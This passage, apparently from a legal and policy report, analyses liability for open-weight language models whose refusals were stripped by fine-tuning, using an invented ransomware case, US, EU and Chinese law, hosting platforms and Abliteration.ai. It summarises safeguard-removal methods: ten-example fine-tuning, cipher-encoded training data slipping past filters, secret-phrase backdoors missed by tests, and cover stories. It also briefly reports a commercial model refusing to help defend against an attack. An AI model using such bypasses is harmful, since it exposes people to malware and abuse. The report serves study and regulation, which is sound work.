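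Controls on open releases would deny American models to foreign researchers and small companies with no harmful purpose, while a determined attacker could use a Chinese model or obtain an American one indirectly. The Just Security article on open-source AI therefore recommends assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release, instead of trying to keep public information from particular people.

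## Compensation after harm

Fines for breaking AI laws go to the state, so someone harmed by a modified model has to sue for compensation. These lawsuits usually rely on rules that courts developed for machinery, cars and carelessness in general.

No court appears to have decided a compensation claim over a model whose refusals a third party had removed. The two Chinese prosecutions over sexual content come closest, but those were criminal cases against people who got around a model's restrictions for their own businesses. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American courts have few precedents on who pays when AI agents cause harm. This lack of precedent matters more because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules.

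Suppose the ransomware in the invented case locks the clinic's records for three days. The clinic loses income, and a patient whose treatment is delayed suffers a lasting injury. The customer who launched the attack is liable to both, but may be impossible to find or have no money. The patient and the clinic would therefore seek compensation from the laboratory, the programmer and the software firm.

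### Negligence in the United States

Compensation law in the United States is mostly state law. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Proving causation requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the connection between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Lawyers call the second requirement "proximate cause".

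| Defendant | What the patient would try to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (original developer) | It released the weights without reasonable precautions, knowing that others could cheaply remove the refusals | Two other people acted deliberately between the release and the injury |
| Programmer (fine-tuner) | They published a model without refusals when they could foresee that a criminal would use it | They are anonymous and may have no money |
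| Software firm (deployer) | It sold the assistant without testing the model or adding filters | It may not have known that the refusals were gone |

A defendant can be negligent without intending harm. If a bank's fine-tuning accidentally weakened a model's refusals, a court would ask whether a reasonable bank would have tested the model before letting customers use it. In judging the laboratory's conduct, the court could consider which precautions were feasible and whether the laboratory had met its regulatory duties.

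The patient would also need evidence about what the attacker could have done with the original model. If a cover story was enough to get the model's help, as it often was with the unmodified GLM-5.3, the programmer could argue that the attacker would probably have succeeded anyway. The same evidence would support the patient's claim against the laboratory, because it suggests that the safeguards were weak before anyone removed them.

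The clinic's case is harder to win than the patient's. Many American courts do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so the clinic might have to persuade a court that locking its files damaged its property.

### Design defects and the missing guard

In a product liability claim, the court looks mainly at the product rather than the defendant's conduct. In many states, the patient would have to prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. She could point to a version of the model trained on filtered data. Keeping the weights private is a less certain alternative, because the laboratory could reply that a model nobody can download is a different product.

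She would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes courts as beginning to accept this and cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed. That ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. The company also ran the chatbot itself, and a court might treat a file of weights differently.

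Even if the model is a product, the laboratory can argue that someone else substantially modified it. A manufacturer is often not liable when a later change to a safe product caused the injury. The states disagree about whether the manufacturer is liable when it could foresee the change.

*Liriano v. Hobart* involved a physical safeguard that someone had removed. Hobart made a meat grinder in 1961 and sold it with a safety guard. A grocery store in New York later acquired the machine, and the guard was removed while the store had it. In 1993 Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had worked there for a week, caught his hand in the grinder and lost it and part of his forearm. Hobart had learned that many buyers removed the guards and began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962, but Liriano's machine had no warning.

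The trial judge dismissed Liriano's design claim because New York law generally protects a manufacturer from such claims when someone removes a working guard. But New York's highest court ruled in 1998 that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about a modification it could foresee. Jurors had put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the store, and a second jury had found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury. A federal appeals court upheld the outcome in 1999.

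Hobart's defence therefore failed because the removal of the guard was foreseeable, but it failed only on the duty to warn. That duty would help the patient less than it helped Liriano. A warning on the grinder might have stopped Liriano from using it, but the patient never sees the model, and the programmer already knows that the refusals are gone. A warning is more useful to the bank or the software firm, and some developers already give one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

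A design claim could still succeed in some courts. New York makes an exception for products that the manufacturer purposely built to work without the safety feature. The patient could argue that the exception covers a model released under a licence that lets anyone alter it. Some other states allow design claims more generally when the manufacturer could foresee the modification.

### When a wrongdoer comes between

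The laboratory would next argue that the programmer and the attacker, not its release of the weights, caused the injury. American courts sometimes treat a later crime as a "superseding cause", which ends the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. But the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception when the earlier conduct was negligent because such a crime was likely. For example, a person who leaves a stranger's front door open cannot easily avoid all responsibility for a burglary that follows.

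The exception fits refusal removal well. The main reason to call the release careless is that someone would probably remove the refusals and someone else would misuse the result. If a court accepts that the release was unreasonable for that reason, it would be odd to excuse the laboratory because the removal and misuse then occurred.

The patient's claim might fail earlier, because a court could decide that the laboratory owed her no duty of care. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no such duty in marketing and distribution to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because the link between any one manufacturer and the victims was too remote. A laboratory whose model has been downloaded by a million strangers could argue much the same. Its argument would be weaker if the patient could identify the model that the attacker used and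 prove that the laboratory's own tests had predicted such an attack.

### Should the original developer pay?

Legal scholars debated liability for other people's crimes long before language models could be downloaded. Robert Rabin's *Enabling Torts* (1999) examines cases in which one person's carelessness gives another the means to do harm, such as handing a car to an unfit driver. Holding the first person liable makes sense if they could have prevented the harm by taking reasonable precautions.

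Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) argues that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little incentive to avoid it, which is an economic reason to look beyond the direct wrongdoer. The programmer and the attacker are more likely than the laboratory to be unable to pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) applies the incentive argument to AI developers, since liability would give them a financial reason to test for risks and build protections before release.

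Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should be strictly liable for some AI harms, which means they would pay however careful they had been. He would also allow punitive damages in cases of smaller harm, to account for the risk of catastrophes too large for any developer to pay for. Ordinary damages awarded after such a catastrophe would come too late to deter it.

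*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, argues that the costs of product liability probably outweigh its benefits for many widely sold products, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already encourage manufacturers to make them safe, and lawsuits are expensive. Fear of losing customers doesn't help much here, since the patient never chose the model and people who want to misuse it may prefer it without refusals. But lawsuits would still be expensive, because both sides would need experts to dispute which model wrote the ransomware and what the original model would have done.

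A car maker can add the expected cost of lawsuits to the price of each car, but a laboratory that releases open weights earns nothing directly from a free download. If it were liable for harm, it would pay for the worst uses while other people kept most of the benefit from the good ones. Strict liability would make that imbalance severe. Negligence is easier to defend, because the laboratory would pay only if it failed to take precautions that were worth taking.

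### Bills in Congress and California's AB 316

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill introduced by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over AI products. According to PolicySoup's page on the bill, it was introduced on 29 September 2025 and is before the Judiciary Committee.

Under the bill, a developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes one exception to strict liability, for harm caused by a substantial modification. The bill's exception is narrower than that summary suggests, because it applies only if the modification is the *sole* cause of the harm.

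A deployer that makes a substantial modification would be liable as if it were the developer. The modification must be a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function, design or use that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Removing a model's refusals may not qualify, because the MIT licence authorises modification and any developer can anticipate that someone will remove them. The developer would then lose its exception, and the deployer that removed the refusals would avoid liability under a rule that seems meant to cover it.

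The deployer might still be liable as a developer. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs a product for their own use or for others, and its definition of design includes fine-tuning. On that reading, a company that trains away a model's refusals is a developer. The programmer could be one too, even though they only publish the model. But a court that adopted this reading would have to explain why Congress wrote a separate rule for modifications if all fine-tuners were already developers.

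The software firm faces a greater risk from a rule about absent developers. If a court has no power over the developer, or the developer is insolvent, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The patient could sue the firm for building its product on a foreign or anonymous developer's model, even if the firm had changed nothing. The firm could then try to recover the money from the developer. The US Senate bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. It would stop developers from using their terms to limit their liability unreasonably, which might make the disclaimer in the MIT licence unenforceable.

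*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would define "substantial modification" to exclude any change that the developer knew or should have known its release would enable. The developer would have to prove that an exception applied. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider how well its refusals resist removal by fine-tuning, and whether the developer tested for such removal before releasing the weights. Refusals would have to be "reasonably robust", a standard that is hard to apply because no developer has found a way to make them last. A second proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect.

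In the House, Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan presented it as a way to hold developers accountable for their agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A developer sued under such a law would probably argue that a copy that a third party has altered is no longer its agent.

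Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). More bills are likely in 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) describes company liability as one of the Democrats' priorities after they won both chambers of Congress in November.

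California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the laboratory, the programmer and the software firm. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame one another. AB 316 would make little difference to the patient, because a human attacker chose the target. It would matter more if the assistant had attacked the clinic without being told to.

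### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) requires a victim to prove damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

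EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. Until a member state does so, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National laws should be very similar, since member states may not be stricter or more lenient on the matters the directive covers.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the clinic would have to use other national laws to recover its own losses. The patient could claim for her injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, or lost income unconnected to an injury or to damaged property or data.

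The European Union treats software as a product whether people download it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information, including "the mere source code of software", is not a product. Model weights are probably better classed as a software component, since they determine what the running system does, though a laboratory might argue that they are only information, a list of numbers that other software reads. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

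The rules do not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects the programmer if they uploaded the altered model as a hobby. The software firm is still liable for a defect in the free component if it builds that component into a commercial product. A free product can still be commercial, so the laboratory would struggle to call its release non-commercial if it published the weights to attract customers to its paid service.

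### Who counts as the manufacturer of a modified model

Under European Union law, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available commercially can be liable as the manufacturer of a new product. Product safety law provides the first tests for whether a change is substantial. Where it has no test, a change can be substantial if it alters the product's risk profile. Removing a model's refusals clearly does that, so a fine-tuner could count as a manufacturer for compensation purposes even if they used far too little compute to become a provider under the AI Act.

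However, the definition of substantial modification in Article 4 also requires a change to the product's original performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. A careful laboratory will have foreseen that someone might remove the model's refusals, and may have tested for it. A fine-tuner could then argue that the modification was not substantial and that they are therefore not a manufacturer. On this reading, the laboratory's diligence would protect the person who removed its safeguards. A court might avoid that result by distinguishing a change that the laboratory planned for from one that it only identified as a risk.

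A fine-tuner who is a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product they did not affect. This defence suits a machine with separate parts better than a model, in which refusals and knowledge depend on the same weights.

A modified model also counts as a new product from the date of the modification. GLM-5.3 went on the market before the new rules applied, but a company that substantially modifies it in 2027 and sells the result in the EU could be liable under them.

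### The original manufacturer's defences in the EU

The laboratory can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the model on the market. It would argue that its model refused to write ransomware and that the programmer created the defect. A company that retrains a model on its own computers cannot use this defence for its own changes, because they happen within its control.

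The patient would reply that the model was defective from the start because its refusals were so easy to remove. Her success would depend on how safe the public is entitled to expect the model to be. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, but the European Union's examples are a distracted machine operator and a child. Deliberately removing a model's safeguards to help criminals is very different from both. An otherwise defective product would still be defective if it carried a warning.

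The laboratory has another defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this would fail for refusal removal, which researchers have described publicly since 2023. If the patient proves that the laboratory's original model was defective, the laboratory cannot reduce what it owes the patient just because the programmer contributed to the damage, although it may try to recover money from the programmer.

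The directive makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the model works, but she still has to identify the product, and malicious code rarely shows which model wrote it.

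### Fault and the Ultraman case in China

China's Civil Code makes people pay for harm they cause through their own fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. It has stricter rules for defective products, but in a case reported in January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service. The user, who had received false information about a university, therefore had to prove that the company was at fault, and he or she lost the case. A provider that had ignored the testing and content rules for generative AI would find it harder to show that it had taken care.

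A separate case from Hangzhou concerned changes that users had made to a model. The defendant ran a platform where people could upload pictures, train a LoRA (a small add-on that changes what an image model produces), and share it. Some users trained LoRAs on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and other users then generated new pictures of him. The company that held the Chinese rights to the character sued the platform.

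The Hangzhou Internet Court found in 2024 that the platform had helped its users infringe the copyright but had not infringed it directly. Ultraman was famous, the add-ons were easy to see on the site, and the platform made money from the service. It should have known about the infringement and could have taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The court ordered the platform to stop and pay 30,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment that December.

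A person harmed by a model whose safeguards were removed could use the same reasoning against a business that profits from the model and ignores obvious signs of danger. The analogy is imperfect because a picture of Ultraman is visibly infringing, while a platform may have to test a model to learn that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The judgment would also be of little help in a claim against the programmer, who uploads one file and earns nothing from it, or the laboratory, which had no part in the change.

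## Platforms that host modified models or sell fine-tuning

The programmer in the invented case used a pseudonym, so a regulator or the injured patient may never find them. The platform that hosts the altered model is much easier to find. Hugging Face has an office in Brooklyn, and in September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models.

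A host controls whether people can find a modified model with an ordinary search. Tse and colleagues consider hosts and deployers the main remaining points of control after a developer releases a model's weights. Researchers can sometimes trace a modified model to its original, which could help a host find copies re-uploaded under another name, but a determined uploader can defeat these tracing methods.

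Users can also move banned models to another host. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors. Users organised to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### Hugging Face's policy and one removal

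In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their refusals, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* for the news site Transformer. That is roughly one in 450 of the models on the platform. The audit in *Safety Direction Adapter* found that such tags are a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost.

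According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can also moderate other models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes the policy gives no criteria for doing so.

Neither prohibition mentions removing refusals. Stokel-Walker points out that a model that answers everything was not necessarily designed for attacks. The clause on malicious code could cover models without refusals, because they will usually write malware on request. But on that reading it might also cover some original models, including GLM-5.3, which often helped with a simulated attack when testers gave it a cover story.

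In early October, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models with refusals removed, including another version of GLM-5.3 that reportedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The platform also still hosted other people's models that were openly advertised for offensive use. The makers of one claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one model and kept the others.

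If the company's rule is that nobody may advertise a model for attacks, the company has not applied it consistently. An uploader could also easily evade the rule by changing the description and posting the same weights again. Testing what models do would be harder to evade, but it would be expensive for the largest models, and a test cannot show why someone made a model.

### Whether a platform should host these models

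Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing models' refusals, calls those refusals "censorship". He says most demand for models without them comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. If a modified model is shared, a small research group doesn't have to make its own, and other groups can repeat its experiments on the same weights. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws.

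When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, a commercial model refused to help with the defence, so the company used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This supports the complaint that closed models refuse too much. It is weaker evidence for hosting models without refusals, because GLM-5.2 is an ordinary release, not a model modified to remove them.

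The main argument against hosting is that it brings these models to people who could not make them. Woodward acknowledges that determined criminals can remove refusals themselves, but thinks offering the modified models to everyone is a different matter. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Transformer that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. The danger is probably greatest with capable models that, unlike GLM-5.3, run on modest hardware.

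Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the editing method behind abliteration, wants a compromise in which researchers study how to customise models without removing nearly every safeguard. A host could also keep the models available but check who wants them and why. That would preserve most of the research benefit, though it would slow independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. Some uploaders already require users to accept conditions before downloading, but criminals can accept the conditions without intending to follow them.

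### When the host also runs the model

Hugging Face stores files and also offers "Spaces", a feature that lets people use a model in a web browser. The model often runs on Hugging Face's own computers, but whoever creates the Space writes the code and decides whether to add a filter.

The European non-profit AI Forensics studied these tools in June 2026. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of the Spaces checked their output, and none checked the user's request or picture. The researchers then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven complied.

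To find out what people request, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. The researchers checked only a sample of these classifications by hand, and their Spaces may not have attracted typical users. Even so, the results make it hard for a host to argue that it could not foresee this misuse.

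In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what it reviews before a Space goes public and how victims can report one. She also asked it to explain its reported statement that it had no technical way to filter requests or outputs across the platform. Building one filter for every Space would be difficult because each author writes different code. But Hugging Face could require authors of image-editing tools to include a filter. The few Spaces that checked images typically used an existing program that detects explicit content.

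### Notice under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host from liability for illegal material its users upload, as long as the host does not know about it. A host that learns of illegal material must act promptly or lose that protection, as European Interest's *Commission* explains. Hosts do not have to search everything they store, but they must give people a way to report illegal material. A report counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis.

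Telling a host that a model is *dangerous* is therefore not enough. No EU law bans a language model just because it no longer refuses harmful requests. Even if someone sent Hugging Face a recording of the programmer's model writing ransomware, the DSA would not clearly require the company to remove the file, though the company's own policy might. The DSA does require hosts to enforce their terms diligently and objectively, which gives some legal weight to the complaint about inconsistent removals. But that rule mainly protects against arbitrary moderation, and a regulator would struggle to use it to make hosts remove every similar model.

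The law is stricter for image tools because a new EU ban covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against abusive sexual images. A precise report about a Space without such safeguards could therefore give the host knowledge of something illegal. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, objects that a ban aimed at apps misses the hosted tools. That criticism is fair when a platform hosts only the weights, but a Space is a working product with a user interface, so it is much more likely to count as a system.

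Authorities can fine violators of the ban up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover and take unsafe products off the market, according to Euronews (2026). The author of the Hugging Face Space is the obvious target for enforcement. The AI Act preserves the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts, and the European Commission does not treat a platform as the provider of a model that someone else uploads. A regulator could still argue that Hugging Face does more than host when it supplies the computers that generate the images.

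Recent judgments may support that argument. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) discusses three rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the hosting exemption. In *Russmedia*, the court held that a host cannot use the exemption to escape its duties under data protection law. The ruling could matter for a model made to imitate a real person, but probably not for one that no longer refuses to help with hacking.

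The DSA's strongest duties, which include assessing and reducing risks across the whole service, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face, with 18 million users worldwide, seems to fall below this threshold, although the DSA also counts visitors without accounts. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the threshold because most sexual deepfakes are on small sites. It also notes that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. Those deadlines do not cover the models that make the images.

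After the AI Forensics study, France's High Commissioner for Children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 30 July 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

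### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the DSA, it generally protects the service even after someone has complained. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that AOL was liable for leaving up posts it had been told were false. Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so Hugging Face does not lose its protection by removing one model and keeping another.

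If the patient in the invented case sued the platform for distributing the programmer's model, the platform would argue that the weights are information from another person. She might reply that a model is a working product rather than a message. Courts have allowed some claims over a platform's own design choices, but a free file uploaded by a user seems closer to what Section 230 was written to cover.

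Section 230 protection is less certain when the platform runs the model, because the law does not cover information that a service helped to create and the platform's computers generate the model's answers. The platform could argue that the uploader supplied the model and the user supplied the request. That defence would be weaker for a business such as Abliteration.ai, which sells access to models that do not refuse requests.

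Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, but a prosecutor would usually have to prove that the host knowingly took part in a crime. Knowing that some strangers misuse hosted models would rarely be enough.

### Chinese platforms

China's Civil Code gives more weight to notice. A platform that receives a proper notice that a user is violating someone's rights must promptly take necessary measures, or share liability for the additional harm. Even without a notice, it can be liable if it knew or should have known about the violation. Hangzhou courts applied this reasoning in the Ultraman case. These rules suit a model made to copy a particular character or person better than a model without refusals, because somebody may report the latter before anyone has used it to violate another person's rights.

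Under China's Cybersecurity Law, a platform that discovers content prohibited by law must stop its transmission, remove it, keep records and report it to the authorities. It is uncertain whether a model's weights count as prohibited content just because the model might later generate such content. In a nonbinding framework described by Tse and colleagues, the country's cybersecurity standards committee goes further, asking model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn people who download models about the risks and specify prohibited uses.

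A Chinese platform that lets the public run a model online probably has much heavier duties. It would be offering a generative AI service, so it would be responsible under the Interim Measures for the model's output, no matter who had removed the refusals.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

A developer that fine-tunes a closed model for a customer and keeps the weights has more control than a host.

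| | Host storing a file | Host running an uploaded model | Developer selling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the training data | Only if the uploader shares it | Only if the uploader shares it | Yes |
| Can test the model first | Yes, at its own expense | Yes | Yes |
| Can filter requests and answers | No | In principle | Yes |
| Can end all use of the model | No | Only on its own computers | Yes |

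The seller of a fine-tuning service keeps the altered model on its own computers, so it cannot claim to have lost control of it, as developers of open-weight models fairly can once they release the weights. The seller can reject the customer's data or refuse to activate the finished model. It also has a contract with the customer, and usually billing details, so the customer is not anonymous.

OpenAI, like Microsoft, now checks both the training data and the finished model. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it screened training data with its own moderation software. Qi and colleagues still removed the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. By 2025, OpenAI's customer guide also described testing finished models on 13 categories of harm and blocking those that failed too often.

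Testing the finished model matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and a provider could inspect every example without finding a problem. A dishonest customer could also teach the model a cipher and then supply harmful examples written in it, which a filter for dangerous text might miss. Tests can miss problems too, for instance if the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, so the provider still needs to monitor requests and answers once the model is in use.

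A provider could also repair safeguards that fine-tuning weakened by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a small add-on, made once from the original model, that strengthens refusals in its fine-tuned versions without retraining them. The add-on raised the Llama models' safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered them. The Qwen models also became safer, but with a sharper trade-off against general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests. The paper does not claim that the add-on can withstand a deliberate attack. A closed fine-tuning service could keep it in place for its customers, but anyone with downloaded weights could leave it off.

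These checks have drawbacks. The bank may not want another company to inspect its customer service transcripts, which may be confidential. A security firm with a legitimate reason to train a model on malware could fail an automatic check. A provider can make exceptions for customers it has verified, but it then has to judge their purposes and keep watching what they do.

Under the law, a provider is less able to shift blame to its customer than an open-weight developer is to shift it to a stranger who modifies its model. The European Commission would probably treat the provider as the modifier, and Chinese rules would make the provider responsible for the output if it offered the tuned model to the public. In an American negligence case, the patient could point to inexpensive precautions that the provider could have taken, and Section 230 might not protect a company that helped make the model.

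The customer shares responsibility with the provider because it chooses the product, knows its users and may have lied about its purpose. Some services that fine-tune open-weight models let customers download the result, so those services have to finish their checks before they hand over the file.

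## Documented cases under the three systems

Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto, California, removes the refusals from other developers' models and sells access to the modified versions. Unlike the programmer in the invented case, it operates openly, with a name, an address and paying customers, so it is a test of whether the law can deal with refusal removal when the responsible party is known.

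### Abliteration.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. Three days later, Abliteration.ai launched a version it had edited to stop refusing requests, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Abliteration.ai keeps the altered weights and charges customers to use the model through an API.

Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists the intended customers as security testers, content moderators, machine learning researchers, businesses that need artificial training data, and defence and government contractors. Some of this work needs a model that will write unpleasant things. For example, a moderation team training a filter for threats needs thousands of sample threats, which many models will decline to write.

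A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and that they can't produce images or video. Customers can also set rules that make the service refuse, rewrite or redact particular requests. Those rules help a business control its own users and staff, but a customer who wants ransomware is unlikely to set a rule against it.

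On 23 October the company added a cheaper model, based on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that researchers had disclosed two serious flaws that same week in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Wright thought the timing was terrible. The company said the model was for product owners and defenders, who had to respond to the flaws, but attackers could also use it to study them.

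Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor who hosts an AI podcast, called the GLM-5.3 version a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in models without safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

In the EU, Abliteration.ai probably has no duties as the provider of a model, because nothing suggests that its edit used close to a third of GLM-5.3's training compute. It may be the provider of a *system*, because its website lets people type requests directly into the model. But a general text tool is not normally high-risk, and the ban on sexual-image systems does not cover text. The Commission's draft guidance would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. An "unrestricted" model might qualify, but the resulting duties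 would not start until December 2027.

Z.AI faces greater legal risk in Europe. It placed GLM-5.3 on the EU market by publishing the weights for download there, so if GLM-5.3 is a systemic-risk model, Z.AI had to plan for refusal removal before the release. It could not easily claim that it was unaware of the danger. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* that Z.AI itself described the model's hacking abilities as having developed faster than expected, and gave its score on one test of exploiting software flaws as 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The Commission could demand Z.AI's risk assessment and fine the company, but neither step would affect the copy that Abliteration.ai already has.

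In China, a company would need to file the altered model before offering it to the mainland public, and the model would probably fail the refusal test. The Interim Measures apply to Abliteration.ai only if it serves that public, in which case the authorities could have the service blocked but would struggle to collect a fine in California. Z.AI is responsible for its own chatbot and API, but not for what an American company does with published weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses China's draft export controls alongside the release, but the controls would not change Z.AI's responsibility because they exempt technology that is already public.

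American regulators could reach Abliteration.ai most easily, but they have little to enforce. The company did not train a frontier model, so California's SB 53 gives it no duties. Gizmodo reports that the federal testing framework released in August exempts all open-source models. That exemption may not cover Abliteration.ai, which keeps its altered weights private, but the framework is voluntary and meant for the largest developers. Wright's *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026) describes a White House summit on 29 September where technology leaders agreed that AI companies should "self-police", in a document that President Trump reportedly called "morally binding". Abliteration.ai is unlikely to police itself, since it advertises its lack of restrictions.

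The remaining claim is negligence. If the attacker in the invented case had used Abliteration.ai, the injured patient could identify a defendant that had deliberately removed the model's refusals and could have checked who its customers were. Section 230 would probably not protect a company that changed the model and generated the answers. Abliteration.ai could reply that security testing is lawful, that a criminal deceived it, and that the original GLM-5.3 would often have given the same help to someone with a cover story.

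The patient would also need evidence that the model wrote the ransomware. Abliteration.ai advertises that by default it does not retain customers' prompts or the model's answers. Many honest businesses want that privacy, but the best evidence might then exist only on the attacker's computer. A court could decide that a company selling help with hacking should have kept some records, though no American court appears to have ruled on this.

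### R1 1776 and political refusals

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published the weights of R1 1776, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1. The original model avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or gave the Chinese government's answers. Perplexity said that it had experts identify about 300 topics censored in China, collected some 40,000 prompts on them and trained the model to answer factually. In Perplexity's own tests, the new model answered these questions and performed about as well as the original on reasoning.

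The EU's duties for model providers began six months later, but Perplexity's change would not have triggered them. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and its original training covered about 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula gives

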